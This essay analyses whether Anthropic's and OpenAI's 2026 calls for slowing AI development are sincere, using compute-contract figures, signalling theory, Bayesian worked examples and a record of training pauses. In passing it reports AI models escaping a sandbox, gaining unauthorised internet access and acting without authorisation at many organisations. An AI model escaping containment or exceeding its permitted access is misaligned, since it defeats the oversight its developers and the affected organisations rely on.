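A company's spending is harder to fake than its optimism. Reports of how much compute Anthropic has agreed to buy range from about $450 billion to about $900 billion because they count different contracts on different dates. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that gives the lowest figure. The New Republic (2026) attributes $475 billion to the same newspaper. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* carries an earlier Reuters report. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) give the company's own totals.

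| Total | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | October draft, in thezvi | Cloud agreements over seven to ten years |
| $518 billion | September draft, in CNA | Deals with six partners, some of which Anthropic can cancel |
| $782–807 billion | Public S-1 of 26 October, added up by Tom's Hardware | Every named deal, including maximum amounts and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November, in Infobae | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
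| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November, in EconoTimes | The same total, updated |

The $518 billion is the sum of deals with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and the chipmaker AMD. The first four make up about 80 per cent of it, and Anthropic must pay that share whether or not it uses the capacity. Tom's Hardware's higher total includes $125–150 billion for Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive from 2028. Anthropic's own total leaves those chips out but is still larger, presumably because it includes contracts that the first public filing did not describe.

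Of the company's $895.4 billion total, $213.8 billion depends on conditions such as financing and permits or comes with a right to terminate, which leaves about $682 billion firm. The November amendment shows $451.6 billion falling due by the end of 2030, which is unrelated to the newspaper's similar figure for cloud agreements.

The firm contracts require companies to pay even for services they don't use. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. If it uses only $80 billion of services, it still owes the other $30 billion.

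Anthropic is not short of money yet. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and $70.7 billion in commitments falls due in the following 12 months. The remaining $381 billion, due by the end of 2030, averages about $117 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year. The critic Ed Zitron calculated in June, when the known commitments were smaller, that Anthropic would need revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay for them. *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026) argues that the industry "cannot afford to slow down", which counts against the idea that companies want a slowdown to ease their financial problems.

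### Slower training and slower sales

Whether a company with a fixed compute bill gains from a slowdown depends on whether training or customer demand slows. Suppose the company must pay for 100 units of compute and uses 30 to serve customers and 70 for training and research. If customers are waiting, it can move 20 units from training to service and serve two thirds more customers for the same bill. But if it loses customers who used 20 units, it loses two thirds of its sales and the bill stays the same.

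Anthropic's real figures are close to this example. Its compute cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27 per cent of the compute cost went on serving customers and at least 66 per cent on training, research and internal use. Because demand exceeded supply, Anthropic could have earned money from any machine it took off training. This supports Mikhailov's argument and means a training delay in a year of shortage probably costs less than it appears to.

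The gain lasts only while customers stay. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third. thezvi attributes the slower growth partly to unpopular Claude models and an impressive OpenAI model. He also concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Slowing down training can hurt a company's sales within a few months if its competitors do not slow down too.

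The best outcome for Anthropic would therefore be a slowdown in training that applies to everyone and leaves sales alone. Amodei's proposed waiting period comes close to that, since it restricts how a company uses a new model in development. The power he proposes to block unsafe models does not, because it could stop a company from selling its best product while its payments for compute continued. A common slowdown could also hurt a company with long contracts, because compute might become cheaper if everyone trained less. Rivals who had committed to less could then buy it at the new price while Anthropic paid the old one.

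Anthropic kept buying computing power after it called for pacing. Invesco judged that September that the company had not changed its investment plans. The stated value of its deals with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google rose by about $60 billion between the draft that Reuters reported on 29 September and the amendment of 2 November. A company that had lost faith in scaling might still want chips to serve customers, but taking on so much more would be strange while two thirds of its compute went to research and internal use.

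A shortage of computing power is therefore the more credible explanation, though only for Anthropic and only for part of what it did. It helps to explain why the company could accept starting a training run late. It does not explain why Amodei wants a law, because a company that lacks chips slows down without one. He would gain from a law that bound competitors with more chips than Anthropic, but then his motive would be rivalry. The idea that the warnings cover for disappointing models remains a conjecture, and both the published scores and the company's purchases count against it.

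## What evidence could separate the four views

An executive could have written Amodei's essay of 30 November, word for word, out of fear, to hold back Google, to impress investors or to cover a wait for new chips. To learn about motive, we need evidence that would differ depending on the motive. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when words can provide such evidence and when only actions can.

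### When words are informative

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled this in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender reveals at most which of several broad ranges the truth lies in. The receiver does better the more similar their interests are.

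Suppose the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and the public wants exactly as much caution as the danger deserves. A company knows the number but wants 10 points more caution. The public then can't rely on an exact figure from the company. If it did, the company would add 10 to the true number, the public would learn to subtract 10, and the company would then add 20.

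The company can credibly send two vague messages, "low" for a danger below 30 and "high" for one above it. The public responds with the middle of the range, 15 or 65. A company that sees a danger of exactly 30 wants a response of 40, which is 25 points from either, so it has no preference between the messages. It prefers "low" below 30 and "high" above 30, so it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted only 5 points of extra caution, three messages could be credible. If it wanted 25 or more, the public could learn nothing from any message.

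Laboratory evidence points the same way. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found that messages became less informative as the players' preferences diverged.

Neither AI companies nor the public want a catastrophe, so the public should be able to learn something from a company's warning. But how much it can learn depends on the motive behind the warning, which it would have to know already. An executive who believes in the danger wants about as much caution as the public would want if it knew what he knows. One who wants maximum alarm, whatever the danger, will always send the most alarming message, so the public has no reason to heed him.

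Some statements carry a penalty if they are false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from lying without penalty to being unable to lie. An S-1 falls between the two, because false statements in it carry legal liability. People who expect to be speaking for years also risk their reputations. Amodei's forecast about a botnet has a deadline, and people will remember if it doesn't come true by then.

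### When actions are informative

A costly signal is an act that is informative because it would be too burdensome for someone who did not mean it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that the burden must be heavier for some people than for others, so a heavy burden alone is not enough.

In his example an employer cannot see how productive applicants are. Some would produce 1 and others 2, and education does not change this. But *y* units of education cost the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive stay out if 2 − *y*\* is below 1, and the more productive study if 2 − *y*\*/2 is above 1. Both conditions hold when

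1 < *y*\* < 2

In that range the employer can tell the two groups apart perfectly. If education cost everyone the same, all applicants would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

Delaying a model is evidence that a company believes in the danger only if the delay costs more than a reputation for caution is worth. Suppose that the reputation is worth $1 billion and that each week of delay costs $200 million in sales. A company that does not believe in the danger would wait up to five weeks to earn the reputation. A company that does believe in it also values the safety work it can do in that time, say at $100 million a week, so it would wait up to ten. A seven-week delay would therefore distinguish them. But if the reputation also helped to sell shares and was worth $3 billion, the insincere company would wait up to 15 weeks, and a seven-week delay would no longer distinguish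 the two.

A delay is poor evidence of what a company believes if it is short of chips, because it then loses little by waiting. Spence noted that a characteristic can be a signal for some types of job and not for others. Similarly, a delay may distinguish a company that believes its warnings from one that uses them as salesmanship, but not from one that is waiting for a data centre. A delay by a company with idle machines would be much better evidence.

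Giving outside evaluators access is another possible sign of good faith, because a company with something to hide has more to lose by doing it. thezvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both withheld some of the access they promised their embedded outside evaluators in September, partly to protect intellectual property. Honest companies have trade secrets too, so these limits do not show bad faith, but they do make the signal weaker.

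### "We will slow down if everyone does"

Much of what the companies have offered is conditional. In June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, as Felstead (2026) describes in Lawfare. In Anthropic's view, a pause by one laboratory alone would accomplish much less, according to Fudan University's summary. In July, Hassabis suggested that frontier companies could coordinate a slowdown if tests uncovered major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. In September, Altman told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).

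A promise like this can be informative even though making it requires no sacrifice. Lecture notes from Columbia University describe a hunt that succeeds only if everyone takes part. Each hunter gains 1 if the hunt succeeds and loses some amount by going, which only he knows. The hunters vote before deciding whether to go. A hunter who would lose more than 1 by going gains nothing by falsely voting yes, because he would then stay at home and the hunt would fail. A yes vote therefore shows that the voter wants to go, as long as people take the votes seriously. The notes also describe an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the votes.

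AI companies have a reason to lie that the hunters lack. A hunter who stays at home gains nothing when the others go, but in the race game described earlier, a company that keeps racing gains when its rival slows down. A company that plans to cheat therefore wants the agreement as much as an honest one does, so a company's promise is informative only if someone would catch it cheating. Amodei accepts this and calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any pacing commitment.

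Even with perfect inspection, the promise costs nothing if the others are certain to refuse. Suppose a slowdown would cost an insincere company $10 billion and sounding responsible is worth $100 million to it. The company will make the promise as long as it puts the chance of agreement below 1 per cent. Above that it will keep quiet or find an objection, so the companies that still make the promise are more likely to mean it.

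A promise is also less likely to take effect the more parties it depends on. If each party has an independent 50 per cent chance of agreeing, a promise that requires one partner takes effect half the time, while one that requires five takes effect about 3 per cent of the time. A company that wanted credit for a promise without having to carry it out would insist on including everybody, especially China. A sincere company that feared being left behind might do the same, but it could show that it meant the promise by naming a few companies, a date and an inspector.

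In June, Anthropic's offer looked very likely to be refused. Felstead (2025) had already argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation is clearly beneficial. According to The Executive Brief, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called the offer a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" and said it was unlikely that anyone would take it up. He was probably right that Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer, but a sincere company could have made the same one.

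By September, it was less certain that the companies would refuse to slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. If they had all expected one another to agree, the endorsements would have been strong evidence that they believed their own warnings. But four days later ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over the idea, and the antitrust problem remained. An executive who foresaw these obstacles could endorse the plan without expecting to have to slow down.

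OpenAI made a different kind of promise in its November statement. According to Anews, the company said it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This promise does not depend on what rivals do, although OpenAI asks them to make it too. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a system surrendered control, so it is hard to see how anyone could show that it had broken its word. Its decision to publish its progress on perplexity is better evidence, because competitors can use the figures whether or not they slow down, though a company might also publish good figures because it wants investors to see them.

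The statements an executive declines to make can also be evidence. Answering yes to Mowshowitz's question about a pause that everyone joins would commit Amodei to almost nothing, since hardly anyone expects China to join. A man who only wanted to sound worried would say yes. Amodei instead calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". This is mild evidence that he writes what he thinks, though a company that wants to keep selling better models would also prefer that answer.

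### A worked example with invented numbers

Most evidence about motive is weak by itself and fits more than one explanation. Bayes' rule is a way of combining it. We multiply the probability of each view by the probability of seeing the evidence if that view is right, and then rescale the results so that they add up to one:

P(view | evidence) = P(view) × P(evidence | view) / (sum of the same product for all four views)

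**All numbers in this example are invented.** A hypothetical company calls for a slowdown. We assume that one of the four motives is its main reason, and we start by giving each a probability of 0.25. The company then delays a model although no accident or order forced it to, moves staff to safety work, and ships its other products on schedule. The table shows how likely each act would be under each view.

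| Act | Belief | Rivalry | Selling | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delays a model unprompted | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Moves staff to safety work | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ships products on schedule | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

For the delay, the products are 0.125, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.125, which add up to 0.325. Dividing each by 0.325 gives the second row of the next table, and the same steps give the other rows. Some rows do not add up to exactly one because of rounding.

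| Probability of each view | Belief | Rivalry | Selling | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After the delay | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| After the staff moves | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| After the products ship | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The delay is strong evidence against rivalry, but it doesn't distinguish belief from lack of capacity. The staff moves do, because a company that only lacked chips wouldn't especially need more safety researchers. Shipping on schedule is then evidence for salesmanship. Overall, belief is still the most likely main reason for the warnings, with a probability of 55 per cent.

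Other inputs give other answers for the same three acts.

| Change | Belief | Rivalry | Selling | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Start with 0.1 for belief and 0.3 for each of the others | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Raise staff moves under shortage from 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Assume that the delay always leads to the staff moves | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
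| Count the delay twice | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

A sceptic who starts with a probability of 0.1 for belief ends up with selling as the most probable view, even though the evidence nearly triples his probability for belief. He and a neutral reader can therefore reason correctly from the same facts and still disagree. Someone who thinks researchers without machines can easily be spared for safety work will give shortage a much higher probability.

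The last two rows concern evidence that is not independent. Multiplying is correct only if, once we know the motive, one act does not make another more likely. If a delay leaves researchers with nothing to train and the company always moves them to safety work, the move is part of the same decision and adds no evidence. The probability of belief then drops from 0.55 to 0.29, slightly below that of selling. It would also be a mistake to count the delay again when the chief executive repeats it in an interview, because this raises the probability of belief to 0.71 without any new fact.

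La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic delayed its training run without any incident to prompt it and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security. Amodei announced both in the same essay, so they may be closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

### What each view predicts

Evidence is more useful if people say beforehand what they expect to find. The table sets out what each view predicts if the motive it proposes is the main one.

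| | Belief | Rivalry | Selling | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Delays** | Follow worrying test results, even when chips are idle | Rare unless rivals must wait too | Short, well publicised and harmless to sales | End when chips or power arrive |
| **Private statements** | Match the public warnings | Discuss whom a rule would hurt | Discuss attention, customers and investors | Discuss missed capacity or disappointing models |
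| **Laws sought** | Strict on whoever has the most dangerous model | Binding, and dearer for rivals | Vague, or unlikely to pass | A common slowdown in training that leaves sales alone |
| **When rivals refuse** | Keeps some costly restraint | Drops its restraint and lobbies harder | Keeps shipping and warning | Slows down anyway, until capacity arrives |
| **Forecasts** | Wrong in both directions, with public corrections | Exaggerate the danger of rivals' models | Exaggerate how capable and how near AI is | Rosier than the company's own test results |

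The row on rivals' refusal is a less decisive test than it looks, because the race argument could lead a sincere company to drop its restraint too. If it did, we should expect it to keep the precautions that barely slow it down, and to openly drop those that slow it a lot and explain why.

Private statements can show that a company is deliberately pretending, but not that its sincere beliefs are biased by self-interest. That bias would show only in a long run of forecasts, since the accuracy of a single forecast is very weak evidence of motive.

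### Two errors

The first common error is to reject a claim because the person making it stands to gain. Hot Air advises readers to work out where people's interests lie before trying to understand what they do. That is sensible advice about motives, but it does not show whether AI is dangerous.

If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence either way. It gives readers no reason to change their view of the danger, so they need other evidence, such as test results.

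Some of Amodei's supporters make the opposite mistake and accept the claim because of who makes it. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister and an adviser to Anthropic, says in NDTV's *Governments Should Listen* (2026), "When the labs themselves are asking for speed limits, governments should listen." The remark is persuasive if a speed limit would plainly hurt the companies. But a limit on all of them can preserve the leading company's position, so it isn't clear that the labs are asking for something against their own interests.

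A true warning does not prove that the person who gave it was sincere. If the danger is real, a salesman also has reason to warn of it, and his warning will come true as often as a sincere person's. A correct forecast shows only that the forecaster knew something or was lucky. To show what he believed, we need to know what he said when he had nothing to sell, or what he did when acting on the belief was against his interests.

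### What ExxonMobil's papers showed

The oil industry is the best-documented case in which internal papers later revealed what a company knew. In 2015 journalists uncovered memos showing that Exxon's scientists had been warning executives about global warming since at least 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked how accurate the company's projections had been.

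They collected 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 scientific papers that ExxonMobil's researchers had written or co-written. Twelve of these documents and papers contained a total of 16 temperature projections, 12 of them from models that the company's own scientists had built or run. The three researchers compared each projection with recorded temperatures from its publication until 2019, or until the projection ended. In a second test, they allowed for wrong guesses about future emissions, since a good climate model can give a bad forecast if people burn more oil than expected.

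Between 63 and 83 per cent of the company's projections were consistent with what happened, depending on the test and on whether projections were counted individually or by graph. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04, which matched independent academic and government models. On a skill score, a perfect forecast gets 100 per cent, and one no better than assuming that the temperature will not change gets zero. The company's projections averaged 67 per cent, and those from its own models 72 to 75 per cent. The predictions that the NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent on the simpler test.

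One of the projections appeared in a confidential 1982 briefing that circulated widely among Exxon's managers. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions", although his company had been making them for about two decades.

Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns against them, so they are not neutral. They disclose this, and the documents are public, so other researchers can repeat the calculations. The study is strong evidence of what the company's scientists had worked out and its managers had been told, but weaker evidence of what Raymond believed, since he could have talked himself into doubting the scientists.

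ExxonMobil publicly played down a danger that its own scientists had measured, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI warn openly about the danger of their own work. An incriminating memo from either AI company might therefore describe the danger as small or the warnings as good for the share price.

Forecasts of AI danger are also harder to check than Exxon's climate forecasts. Exxon's scientists predicted global temperature, which rises gradually and which other people measure every day. There is no comparable measure for loss of control, and an AI takeover either happens or does not. But companies probably also forecast internally how well their next model will score and how often it will misbehave, and those forecasts can be checked within months. A researcher who obtained them could repeat the ExxonMobil study for AI, comparing what each company privately expected with what it told the public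 and with what happened.

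## What the companies have given up

Amodei writes in his November essay that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act. The table lists the main things Anthropic and OpenAI stopped or postponed in 2026.

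| Decision | How long | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps Mythos from the public | Four months, February to June, by Amodei's count | Use inside Anthropic and, from April, by about 50 partners |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, 20 September to 1 October | Sales, and the launch of GPT-6 Sol |
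| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely, but version 6.2 followed in November | Every other model |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Every product already on sale |
| Anthropic holds back some new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse | Models already released |
| Anthropic keeps new frontier models out of capabilities research | 14 days for each model | Safety research, and the use of older models |

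### Six weeks of pretraining

Anthropic decided in the autumn that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could then provide, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if he is not satisfied in January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, copied the key passage of his statement to the forum LessWrong. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported on 3 December that the delay affects only an unreleased generation, so customers lost nothing they already had.

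Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For Anthropic, six weeks would be 46 per cent of a three-month lead or 69 per cent of a two-month lead. It would be between 12 and 23 per cent of a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese developers. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a developer that loses six weeks gives up about as much progress as it made in twelve weeks a year earlier.

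These figures are upper limits, because they assume a run that starts six weeks late also ends six weeks late. Engineers can use the wait to improve the training data and test ideas on small models, and the chips can do other work. Freedom Bunker also relays a claim, from people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, that both companies have unreleased models far more capable than anything they sell. If that is right, Anthropic's next few launches may not depend on the postponed run. A LessWrong commenter called Archimedes similarly wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and was moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

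Only Anthropic knows when the run was originally due to start. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the November date or will see the run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. If the delay is exactly six weeks, the published dates put the original start between 20 and 30 November and the new one between 1 and 11 January. Anthropic told investors about the delay in the prospectus it published on 26 October, so it made the decision before the run was due, and Amodei did not invent it for his essay. Given the legal risk of lying in a prospectus, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something.

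A company that moves a date has not necessarily given anything up, though. In 2024 Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 by the end of the year, then stopped giving a date, and offered no safety reason. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, Amodei said at the time that the hardest parts of the work were usually tasks such as writing software and making models run faster. Training schedules slip for ordinary reasons, and a company that saw in October that its November run would be late could have described the delay as caution. Anthropic expected new machines in December, which makes this suspicion somewhat more plausible.

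Anthropic also had a commercial reason to wait. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft. A thief with the weights could run the model without paying to train it, so a company that cared only about money would want to protect them too. In the essay, Amodei says the purpose was both security and alignment. Waiting for better alignment is stronger evidence that he believes in the danger, because a purely commercial company has much less reason to do it.

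The delay would be hard to fake completely. Amodei says pretraining can take months on tens of thousands of chips, The Decoder reports. Many employees must therefore know whether a run is under way, and the companies that own the data centres can probably tell whether the machines are busy. Another commenter, Jacob Young, expects that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead. He is probably right about an outright lie, but a whistleblower would have less to report if the delay was real and the company had only chosen the most flattering of several reasons for it.

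METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, probably including the weeks in which Anthropic made the decision, but they were there to measure the speed of its research. Companies could remedy this by giving an outside evaluator the planned start date of every large run well in advance. The evaluator could keep the date secret until the company announced a delay. This would establish when the run was due and place almost no burden on the company.

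### The 14-day rule, the held releases and the transfers

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. Staff can keep using the old model during the wait, so the work lost depends on how much better the new one is at research. If the new model would make staff 20 per cent more productive, the company loses 2.8 days of work at the old rate over 14 days, and would lose 12 to 18 days over the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. If the new model would double their productivity, the company loses 14 days of work over the 14-day wait.

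Anthropic has therefore given up little so far by adopting the rule in November. It would have to give up more as AI got closer to building its own successors, which is a sensible design because that is when Amodei thinks a speed limit matters.

Outsiders have no good way of checking the restriction. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei does not say whether anyone logs which jobs use a new model or will publish the log. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, but Anthropic itself decides what counts as exempt work and what counts as capabilities research, and the distinction is often unclear. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful to the people building the next one. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, and he concedes in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies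 as a complete solution".

Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company has already postponed some launches for this reason. Amodei calls the delays "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. They could cost more than the pretraining delay, because Anthropic has already paid to develop the finished models and earns nothing from them while they stay off the market.

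Outsiders can see whether Anthropic releases a new model, but they can't tell which models it would otherwise have released. It had updated Fable and Mythos, its two most powerful lines, only three weeks before the essay, so a short gap would have been normal. After the government's June order forced it to switch both models off, Anthropic also had a plain business reason to fix its classifiers before releasing another model.

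The staff transfers are harder to explain as a business decision. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and security, and Amodei says more than 100 others will follow. Rojas reports that they come from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models for users). Inference engineers help a company serve more customers with the same chips, so moving them during a shortage hurts the business. Pretraining staff are easier to spare while the next run is on hold. Freedom Bunker adds that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up locked-down computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These measures protect both the public and Anthropic's property. The company can also move the staff back whenever it likes, so it matters whether they are still in their new roles a year from now.

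### Claude Mythos

The best-documented case of a company holding back a finished model is Claude Mythos. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but said it would not release it to the public, because its security team had found that it could, if asked, find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 partners so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* lists Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase among them. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the version with added safeguards, to everyone.

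Big Technology asked in April whether "most dangerous" had become a way of saying "most powerful", and whether claims of danger were a cover story for a lack of computing power. iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg article, treats the second explanation as plausible, because Mythos was large and expensive to run and Anthropic could barely meet demand for its existing products. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expected companies to keep their best models private for a combination of reasons, including limited compute, economics, competitive advantage and safety.

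The shortage of computing power would explain why Anthropic gave up so little by holding Mythos back, but not how it chose the customers. Fable presumably costs about as much to run as Mythos, yet Anthropic sold it to the general public from June and was still restricting Mythos to vetted organisations in November. The main difference is the safeguards. If computing power had been the only problem, Anthropic could have charged a very high price or set strict usage limits without mentioning danger.

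Publicity explains how Anthropic announced the model better than it explains why the company withheld it. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned big banks about Mythos, which is attention that advertising could hardly buy. In May, a Mint columnist wrote in *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* that Amodei had "teased" the model as too dangerous to launch while his company raced to get it ready for the market. She thought its power would also help him repair relations with the Trump administration. Most early reports of what Mythos could do came from Anthropic and its partners, so the public had to take much of it on trust.

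thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, decided to trust them. He pointed to the many software flaws that Anthropic had shown publicly and to the cooperation of the world's biggest technology and security companies, which would have noticed a bluff. He also contrasted Mythos with GPT-2, which OpenAI had withheld as a general precaution. With Mythos, Anthropic could name a specific harm and show examples. Keeping the model entirely secret would have avoided the charge of hype, but then the partners could not have used it to repair anything. The partners also included Google, a direct competitor, though Google is one of Anthropic's suppliers as well.

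Anthropic's secrecy did not fully work. A group on the chat service Discord got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Freedom Bunker. This counts against the company's precautions more than its sincerity.

According to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026, in Russian), Amodei said in October that Anthropic had planned to release Mythos in February but took four months to build safeguards. If so, Anthropic held the model back for about two months before telling the public it existed, which suggests that the delay was not a publicity stunt. But the February date comes from Amodei himself, who gave it eight months later, shortly before his company sold shares, and had a good reason to remember the plan that way.

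Tech Trenches quotes him as writing that the wait had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is plausible for sales, since competitors had four more months to catch up before the public could buy anything like Mythos. It is less plausible for research. Mint reported in May that Anthropic's staff had access to the model, so they could use it while they built its successors. Keeping a model from customers for months therefore need not slow AI development.

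Sales did not obviously suffer either. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, even though Fable 5 was on sale for only the last three of the thirteen weeks. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on the market, but Anthropic already lacked the chips to serve its customers and could not have sold much more. Safety best explains who got Mythos, but because of the chip shortage, restricting access cost Anthropic much less revenue than Amodei implies.

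### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the pause to an unreleased model that had escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment for testing. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, OpenAI cited the security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that its coming model, Astra, might cross its own "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI used the time to tighten security and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold.

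OpenAI "wanted to take the time necessary to meet those standards," it wrote in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of the large run to 28 August, ten days later. On 3 September, 16 days after the announcement, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model whose abilities had helped to cause the pause, to its first customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

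The second pause was shorter and covered more. On 20 September a research model got limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company set teams of AI agents to test its defences, repaired the weaknesses they found, and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI still unveiled GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, two days into the pause and minutes after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5.

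Outside reviewers have confirmed that OpenAI had a security problem. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, reviewed its internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this by late October. Their review does not show how much training OpenAI gave up.

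A pause was also easier for OpenAI to bear because chips that are not training models can serve customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that demand for Astra had strained the company's computing capacity so badly that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. OpenAI gave up more during a security sprint after the Hugging Face incident, when it paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and put the engineers to work on securing its systems, according to Brockman in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

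Both training pauses followed an incident, which makes them weaker evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believe. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents. Any company in that position might face lawsuits and angry customers, and would look negligent if it carried on as usual and had a second accident. It would have reason to pause even if its leaders thought further training was safe, just as an airline grounds its planes after a crash even if its executives think flying is safe.

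A pause is stronger evidence that a company believes its own warnings when no incident prompted it, as some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that after an incident, a company that believes its warnings would pause 95 per cent of the time, and one that does not would pause 80 per cent of the time. A pause then multiplies the odds of belief by 95/80, or about 1.2. Now suppose that without an incident, the first company would pause 40 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent. An unprompted pause then multiplies the odds by four.

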